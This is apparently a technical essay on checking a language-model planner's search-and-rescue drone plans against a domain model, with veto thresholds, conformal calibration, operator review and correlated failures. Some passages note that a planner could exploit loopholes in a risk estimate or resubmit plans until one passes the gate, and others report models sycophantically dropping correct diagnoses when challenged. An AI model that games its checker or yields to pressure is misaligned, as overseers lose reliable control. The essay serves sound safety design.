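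Derner tested the gate with three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. On 441 household instructions, the average loss per instruction was 0.28 with the gate, compared with 0.57 when the models chose using the table of losses and 0.83 when they chose without it. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household set and two new robot settings, but it also executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the models choosing without the table. Outside the household setting, the gate's advantage over the models that had the table was smaller, and it was statistically significant in only two of the six model configurations on each of two further test sets.

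The probabilities in this experiment came from the language models themselves, with a correction fitted to 432 labelled instructions, so the results support the loss-based rule but provide no evidence about an independent checker. They also show how a coarse probability can make the rule fail. One version of the gate used only a vote among ten answers from the same model. The votes were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the configuration, so most decisions depended on how much probability the gate gave the other categories after a unanimous vote. Derner set this by adding a fraction of a vote to every category, much like the correction for zero counts described earlier. In one configuration the fitted fraction was 0.56, which turned ten votes out of ten into an 86% probability that the instruction was clear. That was too low for the loss table, so the gate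 executed none of the clear instructions. With a fraction below 0.42, it would have executed every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote.

A domain model that sorts areas into a few broad classes has the same problem. The builder should count the distinct probabilities the model produces and check how many plans would get a different decision if the threshold moved slightly.

### Why a stronger planner needs a new threshold

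As the earlier comparison of two planners showed, a better planner makes a larger share of the same gate's vetoes false. To see when the vetoes still pay, take a checker that stops 60% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. If e is the planner's error rate, the share of vetoes that are right is

0.6e / (0.6e + 0.1(1 − e))

For 1,000 plans, this gives:

| Planner's error rate | Bad plans stopped | Good plans stopped | Vetoes that are right | Vetoes pay if a bad plan costs more than |
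|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 288 | 52 | 85% | 0.2 false vetoes |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% | 3.2 false vetoes |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 6% | 16.5 false vetoes |

The last column shows the number of good plans stopped for every bad one. A team that tested the checker on the weakest planner would find that 85% of its vetoes were correct and might reasonably trust it, but with the strongest planner, 94% of the same checker's vetoes are wrong.

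Suppose a bad plan costs ten times as much as a false veto. With the planner that errs 5% of the time, 1,000 unchecked plans cost as much as 500 false vetoes. The checker reduces this to 295, made up of 95 false vetoes and 20 missed errors at ten each. With the planner that errs 1% of the time, the checker raises the cost from 100 to 139. Under the cost rule, too, flagged plans should be vetoed only in the first case. The rule's threshold at these costs is a 1/11, or 9%, chance that the plan is wrong, and a flagged plan has a 24% chance of being wrong in the first case and a 6% chance in the second.

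A builder who upgrades the planner can often keep the domain model and change the threshold so that the gate stops fewer plans. If a new threshold stopped only 2% of good plans and still caught 40% of bad ones, the cost with the strongest planner would fall to about 80, which is lower than with no gate. Whether such a threshold exists depends on how well the domain model separates good plans from bad ones.

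A stronger planner's errors may also be harder to catch, so the builder has to measure the 60% catch rate again, using more cases than before. A thousand plans from a planner that errs 1% of the time contain about ten bad ones. If the checker stops six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 26% to 88%. The test measures the false veto rate much more precisely, because it includes about 990 good plans.

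### When the domain model itself is in doubt

The cost rule takes p as given, but the model that produced it may be wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a checker that has several candidate theories of how the world works. The checker uses Bayes' rule to weight each theory by combining its prior probability with how well it explains the data. It then judges an action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

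Suppose a planner proposes searching the woods near the toddler's last known point, and the domain model includes three theories about what happened to her:

| Theory | Weight | Chance that the plan is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She walked off alone | 70% | 2% |
| She followed an older child | 25% | 10% |
| Somebody drove her away | 5% | 60% |

The weighted average is 7%, so a gate with a 20% threshold would accept the plan. The cautious method starts with the most likely theory and works down the list, keeping each theory whose weight is at least a chosen fraction of the total weight so far, including its own. The second theory has 25/95, or 26%, of the total at that point, and the third has 5%. A cut-off of 10% keeps only the first two theories, so the highest risk is 10% and the gate accepts the plan. Lowering the cut-off to 4% also keeps the third theory, which raises the highest risk to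 60%, so the gate vetoes the plan.

If the cut-off is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the cautious estimate, however long the system runs and even if conditions change. For example, if the true theory has a prior weight of 20% and the builder wants 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the cut-off must be below 1%. At that level, the rule includes the third theory and vetoes the plan. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the builder has to assume a minimum prior weight for it. The guarantee does not apply if the true theory is missing from the list.

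Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action gave a random reward, and a reward that was too high caused an explosion that ended the game. The player had to learn from its rewards which actions were dangerous. Over 10,000 games, a very low cut-off blocked almost every action, so the player avoided explosions but earned little. A cut-off close to 1 blocked few actions and led to frequent explosions. At moderate cut-offs, the cautious method performed much like the simple weighted average, sometimes with lower rewards and more explosions. The guarantee holds, but the experiment gives a builder no clear reason to prefer the method to averaging there. Bengio and colleagues list preventing excessive caution as an open problem, along with the danger that a planner might learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

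The game also shows how small risks accumulate. It lasted up to 25 steps, and a 10% chance of an explosion at each step gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion over 25 steps. Even a gate given the true risks allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%. If a search involves 25 independent decisions and the team will tolerate a 10% chance of serious harm overall, each decision can carry a risk of only about 0.4%.

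*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) builds on this idea of a guardrail by proposing a checker that rejects an AI system's action if the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. The checker can also reject a question whose premise has almost no probability, because estimates that depend on such a premise are unreliable. A search model's estimates are similarly unreliable when a case resembles nothing in its records.

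Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the harm from releasing a prediction with the harm from withholding it. Their checker withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 2% to 3% adds 0.42, and one from 20% to 30% adds 0.54. They also set a separate limit for the whole deployment, because the risks from many acceptable decisions can add up to an unacceptable total. They leave several ways of managing that limit over time to future work. They specify what the predictor must do but do not build one.

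Comparing the plan with the alternative makes sense in a search, where a child may be in danger whether or not the drone changes course. If the new plan lowers her risk from 30% to 20%, a gate that checked only the remaining 20% could veto it, while one that compared the two risks would accept it. However, the 2026 framework assumes that withholding is the conservative choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. Search and rescue is one of them, so the builder has to estimate the harm of the fallback as carefully as the harm of the plan.

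### Thresholds from held-out cases

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from held-out cases and does not need correct probabilities. The score only has to be higher, on the whole, for riskier plans. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the gate will then stop many good plans.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use a form of it called conformal risk control for an AI agent that operates a phone. A separately trained model gives each proposed tap or swipe a risk score, and the system carries out the action if the score is below a threshold. The builder chooses the highest threshold for which

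(bad held-out plans that pass + 1) / (held-out plans + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 199 held-out plans and a limit of 5%, the threshold can rise until nine bad plans pass, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 5%. The 1 added to the nine covers the case where the next plan is bad and passes. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 held-out plans, and with exactly 99, no bad plan may pass.

The guarantee limits the share of all proposals that are both bad and accepted, which is easy to confuse with the share of accepted plans that are bad. Feng and colleagues confuse the two when they say a 1% limit keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out by itself. Suppose the limit is 5%, the planner makes 1,000 proposals and the gate accepts 200. Up to 50 bad plans may pass, a quarter of those accepted. Any report of the gate's performance therefore has to give both the limit and the coverage, which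 is the share of proposals the gate accepts.

The limit also doesn't account for the harm done by false vetoes. If only two of the 199 held-out plans are bad, accepting every plan gives 3/200, or 1.5%, which is below a 5% limit, so the gate vetoes nothing. That avoids some of the unnecessary vetoes from the base-rate example, but the method doesn't show whether a stricter gate would have been worth the extra false vetoes.

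The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of held-out cases, so a particular threshold may still let through more than 5%. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a method called Learn-Then-Test gives a stronger assurance. It treats "the risk at this threshold is above the limit" as a hypothesis and uses a threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. If the builder tests thresholds from the strictest upwards and stops at the first failure, a threshold can let through only four bad plans among the 199, instead of nine, to give 95% confidence in a 5% limit.

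Both methods assume that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. A new planner or a move from Yosemite to Arizona breaks that assumption. Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the kinds of cases that are more common in use than in the held-out set. If toddlers make up 10% of the held-out searches but 30% of the new ones, each held-out toddler case counts three times as much. This corrects the mix of cases, but it cannot help if toddlers in the new region behave differently.

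Decisions within a single search also depend on one another, so 200 plans from five searches provide much less evidence than 200 plans from 200 searches. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this for robots by using complete tasks to calibrate the threshold for requesting help, because one doubtful action can change everything that follows. The equivalent for a search gate is to replay whole missions and count how many went wrong.

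When missions are replayed with a stricter threshold, the risk does not always fall, because a stricter gate can lead the planner to propose a worse plan. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) addresses this in a study of damaged robots choosing routes, using 100 robots for calibration. For each robot and safety margin, it takes the highest loss found at that margin or any stricter one. The study also counts falling back to a safe default as zero loss, so a system that always fell back would have zero loss overall. A search team cannot make that assumption, since a drone that never follows a clue may leave the missing person outdoors overnight.

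Derner compared the cost rule with a conformal-style rule on the same probabilities. The average loss on household instructions was 0.28 with the cost rule and 0.38 with the conformal one. In the new robot settings and on an outside benchmark, the two rules differed by less than 0.01. The comparison favours the cost rule because it measures the loss that rule minimises. A builder who can estimate both losses should therefore start with the cost rule, and can add a conformal limit to cap missed errors in case the probabilities are wrong.

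## What to do when the planner and the model disagree

A veto shows that the planner and the domain model disagree, but not which of them is wrong. If the planner proposes searching the stream beside the mittens and the map gives the stream almost no probability, the planner may be wrong, since the mittens could belong to another child. But the model may also be missing something, since the photograph could show fresh tyre tracks and pSAR has no variable for a lift in a car.

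The psychologist Paul Meehl described this problem in the 1950s. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then somebody learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula may still be right about professors in general, but it has no term for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90% figure.

But experts see broken-leg exceptions far too often. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's later summary of 136 studies in many fields. No more than 5% of them found experts' informal predictions more accurate than statistical ones, though the rest include ties.

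Those studies compare whole sets of predictions, whereas a veto concerns only the cases where the expert departs from the formula. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, measured such departures among bail judges. When they overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They appear to have made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking events. These findings are about judges, but a language model planner could also give too much weight to a striking clue, such as a pair of red mittens.

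However, departing from a score is not always a mistake. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which outcomes improved when caseworkers could see an algorithm's risk score, even though they did not focus their investigations on the children with the highest scores. They used other information to target their investigations better.

### Testing whether the planner adds information

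A builder can test whether a planner's proposals contain information that the domain model lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed the test for human experts. Its null hypothesis is that, among cases with the same inputs X, the expert's prediction Ŷ is unrelated to the outcome Y. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
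2. Count the expert's errors.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two predictions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled data sets with fewer errors than the real one, counting ties as half.

If the expert was only reacting to X, swapping predictions between identical cases should help as often as it hurts.

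Alur and colleagues applied this test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians' decisions to admit or discharge were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted only patients who scored above 7 on a standard risk score was right 79% of the time. Yet among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for the score's nine inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair would have changed the number of errors in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those it would have added errors. The physicians were using something the score leaves out, perhaps whether a patient was taking blood thinners.

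A matched comparison can test whether a planner adds information beyond the domain model's probabilities. For example, an evaluator could go through 200 past searches for missing people and pair the area the planner proposed in each with another area to which the domain model gave the same probability. Suppose searchers found the person in one of the two areas in 24 searches, and in the planner's area in 18 of those. If the planner added no information, the probability of a result at least that good would be about 1%.

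The planner must not have influenced the searches. If a drone searches the planner's area first, it may find a person who is only walking through, and the planner will seem to have predicted the person's location. Alur and colleagues' test does not cover predictions that affect the outcome. The searches should also be more recent than the planner's training data, which may otherwise include news reports of the rescues. The domain model's probabilities should date from before the planner's rating of the clue changed the map; otherwise, X already includes part of the planner's contribution.

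Passing the test does not show that acting on the planner's information would help. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) extended the test from predictions to actions, using records of 5,269 meetings between college advisers and students. Five kinds of intervention passed, and the researchers estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on information that no algorithm had. But they prove that records alone cannot show whether the interventions helped, because an adviser could pass by suggesting career counselling mainly to students who would have done well anyway.

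Information that improves a prediction has no value to a gate if it never changes the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, combined an X-ray classifier with the opinions of five radiologists on five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. When false positives and false negatives were weighted equally, the opinions that improved the prediction most also tended to matter most for the decision. The researchers then weighted false positives five times as heavily as false negatives, so a positive decision was best only when the probability exceeded 83%. In 18 of the 25 pairs, the radiologist's opinion now never changed the best decision. Among the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, 97.4% on average had no estimated decision value. Strong disagreement alone is therefore not a good reason to spend time on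 a case.

### Blocking the plan, replacing it or taking a closer look

The simplest response is to block the plan and continue with the current task. This suits plans that take a lot of resources or are hard to reverse, as long as the current task is nearly as good and the planner has been right no more often than chance in past disagreements with the model.

The system can also replace the plan with the domain model's first choice. The evidence on expert judgment favours this when the domain model has the better record, but the system then relies on that model alone. pSAR's gate always accepts pSAR's own top area, so nothing checks the replacement.

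A better record has to mean less total harm as well as fewer errors. About 42% of the patients in the bleeding study needed hospital care. For every 1,000 patients, the physicians sent home about four who needed it and admitted about 440 who did not. The more accurate rule would have sent home about 113 who needed it and admitted about 93 who did not. The rule is the better choice only if sending home a patient who needs care is less than about 3.2 times as harmful as a needless admission.

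Gathering more evidence is often better than either response if the evidence is easy to get. In simulations by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, a drone photographed a blurred red object in a tree that could have been a lost girl's hat. Because a closer look would take little effort, the drone took one without asking anyone, and the system then determined that the object was not the hat. If an inspection would take too much effort for its expected benefit, the system saves the picture and its location for an operator or the swarm's planner to consider later.

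Whether a look is worthwhile depends on how close the case is to the threshold. At the costs used earlier, a bad plan wastes 40 minutes, a false veto wastes 10, and the gate should veto plans with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Suppose a two-minute inspection gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad:

| Chance that the plan is wrong | Expected loss from an immediate veto | After a favourable inspection | Expected loss with the inspection |
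|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5 minutes | 4% chance of being wrong, so accept | 3.75 minutes |
| 90% | 1 minute | 50% chance of being wrong, so still veto | 3 minutes |

In the first case, the inspection halves the expected loss. In the second, it wastes two minutes because the gate would veto the plan whatever the drone detected.

### Pooling the two probabilities

A hard veto uses only the domain model's probability. Pooling combines it with the planner's evidence, weighting each according to its past performance. In the invented test above, the person was in the planner's area 18 times and in the equally likely alternative six times. This suggests that the planner's proposal should multiply an area's odds by about three.

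Suppose the map has three areas of equal size, and compare pooling with a hard veto on any area that has less than half the top probability. The mittens lie beside the stream, which the toddler would need 90 minutes to reach:

| | Woods | Meadow | Stream | Hard veto on the stream? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes, domain model | 55% | 44% | 1% | Yes |
| After 10 minutes, pooled | 54% | 43% | 3% | Yes |
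| After 90 minutes, domain model | 45% | 35% | 20% | Yes |
| After 90 minutes, pooled | 32% | 25% | 43% | No |

The last row comes from multiplying the stream's 20% by three and rescaling 45, 35 and 60 to add up to 100%. Both methods keep the drone in the woods after ten minutes. After 90 minutes, the hard veto still keeps it there, while pooling makes the stream the best place to search.

Because the sample is small (18 successes out of 24), the 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from about 1.1 to 9, and at the lower end the woods remain the best area. The builder also needs to avoid counting the clue twice. If pSAR had already tripled the stream's odds because of the mittens, pooling would triple them again, giving the stream 69% instead of 43%.

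Averaging the planner's stated probability with the domain model's is simpler but riskier. If the planner gives the stream 90% after ten minutes and divides the rest equally, the average is about 46% for the stream and 30% for the woods, so the drone flies to the stream, which the girl could not have reached on foot. Any area to which the planner gives 90% gets an average of at least 45%, even if the domain model rules it out. Better calibration would not fully remove this risk. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that a fixed rule for combining calibrated forecasts can be less accurate than every individual forecaster.

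Pooling is suitable when the system can reverse the decision and the planner has a measured record. Where a bad plan could do serious harm, the builder should also keep a hard limit, because pooling lets a persuasive enough planner outweigh the check.

### Asking for another plan

The system can also send the planner an objection and request a new plan. How much the reply reveals about the original plan depends on the language model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would change their diagnoses of published medical cases when challenged. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the challenge favored the correct diagnosis, and 97% of the time when it was right and the challenge favored a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o is also the planner in the drone system, so if it drops a plan after an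 objection, that is almost no evidence about whether the plan was bad. Versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched much less often, in 26% to 28% of cases when they were wrong and 6% to 7% when they were right.

Giving reasons with a mistaken objection had opposite effects on two models. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 46% of the time when the objection came with reasons and 17% when it did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 43% of the time with reasons and 74% without. Newer planners may behave differently, so a builder has to test the planner they will use with both correct and mistaken objections.

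The veto message should not name the area that the domain model prefers, because the planner may simply copy it. In one study of medical diagnosis, models copied clinicians' suggestions even when told to do their own analysis. The share of runs in which the model and clinician had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 66% to 94% after the model saw the clinician's list. If a planner copies the preferred area, its plan will pass the domain model's check, but their agreement is no longer independent evidence. It is safer to give the fact behind the veto, such as a 90-minute walk, and state that it may not apply. In a related experiment, misleading input from a clinician reduced the share of cases in which GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a statement that the clinician was unsure eliminated this drop.

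Every new attempt also gives a bad plan another chance to pass. If the gate lets through 40% of bad plans, the chance that at least one of three independent bad proposals passes is

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

To keep that chance below 10%, the gate would have to let through no more than 3.5% of bad plans. Proposals are rarely independent, however. If the planner resubmits the same area, the domain model gives the same score and the extra risk is small. If the planner can see the scores, it can adjust its proposals until one passes, which makes the risk larger than the calculated value.

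A plan that passes after several refusals also deserves less trust than one that passes at once. Suppose the planner reads 80% of clues correctly and proposes only good plans for them, but misreads the other 20% and proposes only bad ones. The gate passes 90% of good plans and 40% of bad ones. For 1,000 clues:

| Attempt | Good plans that pass | Bad plans that pass | Accepted plans that are good |
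|---|---|---|---|
| First | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Second | 72 | 48 | 60% |
| Third | 7 | 29 | 20% |

The second and third attempts together add 79 good plans and 77 bad ones. The second attempt may be worthwhile, depending on the costs, but four out of five plans accepted on the third are bad.

A builder should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep a record of refusals that both the gate and the operator can use. The limit should apply per clue rather than per drone, because otherwise seven drones with three attempts each would have 21 attempts at the same clue. The record should identify plans by area and clue, so the planner cannot get around a refusal by rewording the plan. After the last attempt, the drone continues its current task or an operator decides.

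### When to ask a person

CAIRN, the earlier drone system by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, has a rule for when a drone needs an operator's permission. The system assigns each of five search strategies a probability of being the one most likely to lead to the missing person. The rule depends on whether one strategy dominates:

| Search strategy | One strategy dominates | No strategy dominates |
|---|---|---|
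| Region | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Waterways | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Trail | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Shelter | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Contour | 0.05 | 0.12 |

A drone needs approval to leave a dominant strategy. When region search dominates, a drone also needs approval to move between two weaker strategies, but not to switch to region search. When no strategy dominates, a drone only has to notify the operator when it switches among strategies within a set margin of the top one, and any other switch needs approval. Contour search is outside that margin in the example, so switching to it needs approval. The example implies that the margin is at least 2 percentage points and less than 11.

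This rule brings in a person when a new clue contradicts a confident model, which is when a fact the model doesn't account for matters most. In one simulated search for a lost girl, a drone found a red hat by a lake while region search was the dominant strategy. The hat made a waterways search much more probable, but not enough to change the strategy automatically. An operator approved the switch, and a drone found the girl on the lakeshore. The probabilities depend partly on numbers that the team set by hand. They also change with the planner's own ratings of clues, so a misread clue can make it easier to act without permission.

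Operators can review only a limited number of plans. When Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues ran pSAR without updating its map for the clue, the gate sent operators 43% of the plans for clues in the expected area and 30% of those for remote clues, or about 39% of all plans in the test. At five minutes per review, one operator working without a break could keep up with a system that produces about 31 plans an hour.

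A gate in front of a good planner can cause alert fatigue, because most of its vetoes are false. Someone who is right to dismiss nearly every veto may stop reading them, and then dismiss the one that matters. Hospitals have long had this problem. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides were probably right, since many alerts are irrelevant to the patient.

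It therefore matters which plans the operator reviews. Shah and colleagues compared ways of choosing which X-rays a radiologist should review. When missed disease and false alarms were weighted equally and the radiologist could review 10% of cases, choosing at random raised the share of correct decisions by 3.9 percentage points. Choosing cases where the radiologist was likely to add information raised it by 4.6 points, and choosing those closest to the decision threshold raised it by 7.4. The best method, which also estimated whether the radiologist's likely answer would change the decision, raised it by 8.8. When missed disease was weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm, the last two methods performed almost equally well. A builder with little data on reviewers can start by sending operators the plans nearest the threshold.

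Reviewers don't always improve on the system they review. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm. In another laboratory study, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In one trial, judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time. Most of the bail judges who overrode the algorithm would have done better to follow it. A builder should therefore record each operator's decisions and their outcomes, and can run the test of Alur and colleagues on operators as well as on the planner.

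Explaining a veto may not help the operator judge it. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, which found that explanations can change how much people rely on advice without necessarily helping them recognise when it is correct. Facts the operator can check are probably more useful than an argument. If the screen shows that the veto is based on a 90-minute walk and a last sighting ten minutes ago, an operator who knows the sighting was mistaken can correct it.

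Operators should also write down why they approve a plan that the gate stopped. Schechtman and colleagues read advisers' free-form comments and found that the advisers used information the algorithm did not have, about students' money problems and personal circumstances. Operators' notes could similarly show what a search model is missing. If several approvals mention tyre tracks, the builder knows that the next version of the map needs a term for people who leave by car.

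## Measuring whether the two fail on the same cases

When the planner and the domain model disagree, an operator can look at the plan. When the planner is wrong and the gate accepts its plan anyway, nobody does. How often that happens depends on how many mistakes each of them makes and on whether they make them on the same cases. One case can defeat both for four main reasons:

- both receive the same wrong input, such as a last known point in the wrong valley;
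- both rely on the same source, such as one handbook behind the planner's prompt and the domain model's probabilities;
- the planner's output changes the domain model before the check;
- the case is hard for any method.

Each has a different remedy, so a builder needs to know which of them is causing the overlap.

### Shared inputs and shared sources

Suppose a witness confuses two trailheads. A planner told to search near the last known point proposes the wrong valley, the domain model assigns most of its probability to the same valley, and the gate accepts the plan. A better planner or map would not help, because the error is in the witness's report. A second source for the location, such as another witness or a phone record, might help.

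In the drone system of Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues, the most dangerous shared input is probably the clue's estimated position. If the estimate puts the mittens on the wrong side of a river, the planner proposes areas on that side, and pSAR raises the probability of the same areas. A wrong last known point does less harm because the stage of the planner that chooses areas doesn't receive it. The error distorts the probability map but not the plan, so the two are more likely to disagree.

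The team's designs also share sources. CAIRN, the earlier system, can add 73 pieces of guidance to its prompts, drawn partly from Koester's handbook, and pSAR's walking speeds draw on the same handbook. If the handbook understates how far toddlers walk in open country, a planner and a map that rely on it will both favour areas too close to the starting point.

That is not a reason to throw the handbook away, because a domain model built without the best available data would make more mistakes of its own. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows the trade-off:

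both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For a veto, p₁ is the share of cases in which the planner is wrong, p₂ is the share in which the gate would pass a bad plan, and ρ is the correlation between the two failures. If the planner is wrong in 10% of cases, the gate would pass a bad plan in 20%, and the correlation is 0.25, then both fail in 5.0% of cases. If removing the handbook cuts the correlation to 0.1 but raises the gate's failure rate to 35%, both fail in 4.9% of cases, so the greater independence barely reduces joint failures.

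### When the planner's output feeds the checker

CAIRN's probabilities for its five search strategies, which help decide when a drone needs permission, change whenever the language model interprets a new clue. For the strategy that the language model recommends, the rule of Cleland-Huang and colleagues is

new belief = (1 + γ) × old belief / (1 + γ × old belief)

The beliefs in the other strategies shrink so that the total stays at 1. Half of γ comes from the clue's relevance, a quarter from confidence in the identification of the object and a quarter from confidence in what the clue implies for the search. The language model rates the clue's relevance and the confidence in its implication as high, medium or low, and the system converts these ratings to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1.

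If all three ratings are high, γ is 0.8. The clue then raises the belief in a waterways search from 0.12 to about 0.20 (1.8 × 0.12 = 0.216, divided by 1.096) and lowers the belief in a region search from 0.65 to 0.59. After three such clues, waterways leads by 0.44 to 0.41. Low confidence in the object's identification makes little difference. If it were only 0.1 and the other two ratings stayed high, γ would still be 0.625.

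In the earlier example with no dominant strategy, the belief was 0.12 for contour search and 0.23 for region search, so a drone needed approval to switch to contour search. If the language model wrongly rates a clue as strong evidence for contour search, the beliefs become 0.20 and 0.21. That gap is inside the margin, so the drone only has to notify the operator. In CAIRN's published sequence, the permission decision comes before the belief update, so the misreading weakens the check on later plans.

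Multiplying by 1.8 is correct if such clues turn up 1.8 times as often when the recommended strategy is the right one as when it is not. But the CAIRN team chose its values by judgement, and the update gives a misread clue the same weight as a correctly read one.

pSAR has a similar weakness, because its map update also depends on the planner's relevance rating. That rating therefore partly decides whether the planner's own plan passes.

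In tests, the planner rated relevance correctly for 57 of 60 clues and accepted none of the ten irrelevant ones. With only ten irrelevant clues, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrongly accepting one reaches 31%. At least some of the ten were easy to reject, such as an old boot in a search for a three-year-old, and a clue like another child's red mittens would be a harder test.

The planner also dismissed three relevant clues, either because a bird hid part of the object or because the planner failed to classify campfire smoke as relevant. A dismissed clue produces neither a plan nor a map update, so the gate has nothing to check. The system shows dismissed clues to the operator, but reviewing them is optional.

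The mittens may really be hers, so the map should still include clues. But a builder can run the gate twice, once with the update and once without it. If a plan passes only on the updated map, its approval depends on the planner's rating of the clue. An operator should review that plan, unless past cases show how much weight to give the planner's ratings.

### Cases that are hard for any method

Two systems with separate inputs and sources can still fail together because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 80% of searches are easy and 20% are hard:

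| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner is wrong | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Checker would miss a bad plan | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| Planner is wrong and checker misses it | 1% | 24% | 5.6% |

The true rate of undetected errors is 5.6%, higher than the 3.2% obtained by multiplying the planner's overall error rate (10%) by the checker's overall miss rate (32%). The two fail independently within each group, and the excess arises only because both do badly on the hard cases. The checker misses 56% of the planner's errors, but a builder who tested it on bad plans spread evenly over all cases would measure a miss rate of 32%.

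In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. If the programs failed independently, the chance would be just the square of the average θ, so on average they fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others.

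*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended this to programs developed by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. A covariance then replaces the variance. It is 2.4 percentage points in the example above, but it can also be negative. If the checker missed 35% of bad plans in easy cases and 20% in hard ones, its overall miss rate would still be 32%, but only 2.6% of cases would end in an undetected error.

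The best theoretical argument for checking a language model with a domain model instead of another language model is that the two may fail on different cases. Snow, for instance, may make photographs hard to interpret without making a map of walking times any less accurate. The argument holds only if the two do fail on different cases, so a builder has to test that.

### What separately written programs showed

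In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

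Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Yet eight programs failed at once on some inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, the chance of even one such input among a million would have been below one in a trillion. Many of the faults that caused these joint failures were in unrelated parts of the programs, so comparing the code would not have revealed that they would fail together.

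Voting in groups of three still lowered the average failure rate to 0.004%, about a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.00015%.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual student programming and inadequate testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available, and that the critics had never tested for independence. A NASA-led group later tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

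One critic raised an objection that matters more for a veto. He or she argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most of its programs make similar errors, and that programs that fail in different ways do less harm. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is true of a missile defence system, but a veto is supposed to stop bad plans, even if it offers no alternative. If the planner proposes one wrong valley and the domain model gives a higher probability to another, the gate may still stop the plan. The relevant failures are those in which the planner proposes a wrong plan and the gate accepts it.

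### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

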